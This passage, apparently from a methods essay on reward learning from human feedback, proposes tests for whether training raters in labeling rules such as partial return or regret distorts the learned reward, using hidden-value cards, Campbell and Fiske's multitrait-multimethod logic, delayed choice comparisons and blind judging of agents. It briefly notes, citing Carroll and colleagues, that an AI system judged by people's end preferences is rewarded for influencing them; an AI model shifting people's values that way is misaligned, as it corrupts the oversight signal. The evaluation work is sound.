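The average is the same in all three rows, so a designer who looked only at it could not tell perfect recovery from complete substitution. The delivery game could not distinguish the two either, because $c$ and $c_T$ were both 1. The spaceship follow-up changed the points, but they were still the same for everyone.

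To detect loss, the cards have to differ in something the rule might leave out. If some cards pay a bonus for early arrival and the learner can't distinguish them from the rest, the labels have lost the information about that bonus. The test can also reveal selection. If the designer removes 10% of the raters whose cards favour coins but 60% of those whose cards favour punctuality, her screening is removing people for their goals.

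The test can't detect value change, because the values come from the cards. Success would show only that the scheme works for clear values that people can look up. A rater's own view of how much a delay matters is vaguer than a number on a card, and might shift toward the trainer's view more easily.

### Training groups in different rules

A second test uses an idea from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that agreement between two similar methods is weak evidence that either measures what it should. Two questionnaires may agree because the same people tick "yes" to everything. Agreement between a questionnaire about sociability and ratings from a person's friends is better evidence, because the two methods are unlikely to share the same fault. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between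 different methods convergent validity.

With raters, the designer would randomly assign people to training in partial return or in regret, then give each group's labels to a learner that assumes the rule that group was taught. If both groups express the same underlying values, the learners should recover similar rewards. If a coin instead comes out as worth three moves in one group and half a move in the other, at least one of the rules, or the way people followed it, has distorted the result, but the comparison can't show which.

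The comparison is fair only for values that can be inferred from labels under both rules. For partial return, the test needs clips of different lengths. Regret labels may not reveal the goal's value. If the best route always ends at the goal, raising its value from 50 to 500 points adds the same amount to every alternative and leaves regret unchanged, so a disagreement about that value would not be evidence against either group's labels. The designer should compare how many moves a coin is worth, which can be inferred under both rules if the clips are varied enough.

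Agreement can also mislead, because if both trainers teach that a coin is worth one move, both learners will recover that number. Campbell and Fiske also required that measures of different things not agree too closely. The designer can apply this requirement by combining the test with the private goals. Under both rules, the estimates should be near 3 for people whose cards value coins at 3, and near −1 for people whose cards value them at −1. If the estimates for everyone trained in one rule are near the same number whatever their cards say, the training has determined the result.

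### Comparing choices before and after a delay

The third test checks whether training changes raters' own values, so it needs a task on which raters already have opinions. They drive a vehicle themselves or answer a neutral question before the training, and again a month later. An untrained group follows the same schedule, because people's choices also change for other reasons.

Suppose trained raters took a detour for a coin 30% of the time before the training and 42% a month later, while the untrained group went from 30% to 38%. The training would then account for 4 of the 12 percentage points of change. Carroll and colleagues define influence in much the same way, as a departure from how the person's reward function would have changed without the AI system. The change in the untrained group is an estimate of how the trained raters would have changed without the training.

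Those 4 points could reflect a changed value, a habit or a skill that the raters kept. To distinguish them, the designer could change the map so the old routes no longer work, or deduct part of the raters' payment for each coin. People acting out of habit should mostly stop making detours, whereas people who had come to care about coins might continue.

This test does not assess the labels. Raters could follow a score sheet for an hour without changing their values, and they would pass even though their labels contained no evidence of those values. The test also does not detect the effects of selecting raters, because everyone the designer follows up may have passed the same screening.

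### Asking raters to judge the result

The last test comes closest to measuring what the designer cares about. She trains one agent on the reward function learned from the trained raters' labels and another on untrained people's labels, then shows raters complete trips by both. The raters say which trips they prefer without knowing which agent made them. If the rater training taught people to ignore delay, the first agent may wander around collecting coins, and raters who dislike this can now object, which they couldn't do while following the labeling rule.

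The judges have to include people who did not go through the training. Trained raters may still apply the rule they learned, or may have come to share the trainer's values, and either way they will approve of the result. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that judging an AI system only by what people want at the end rewards the system for influencing them. The designer should also include the people she screened out. If they dislike the agent much more than the other judges do, the screening has affected what the agent learned.

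The judges should also see the agent drive on new maps, with the goal and the coins in different places, because an agent with the wrong reward function can still drive well on the map where it was trained.
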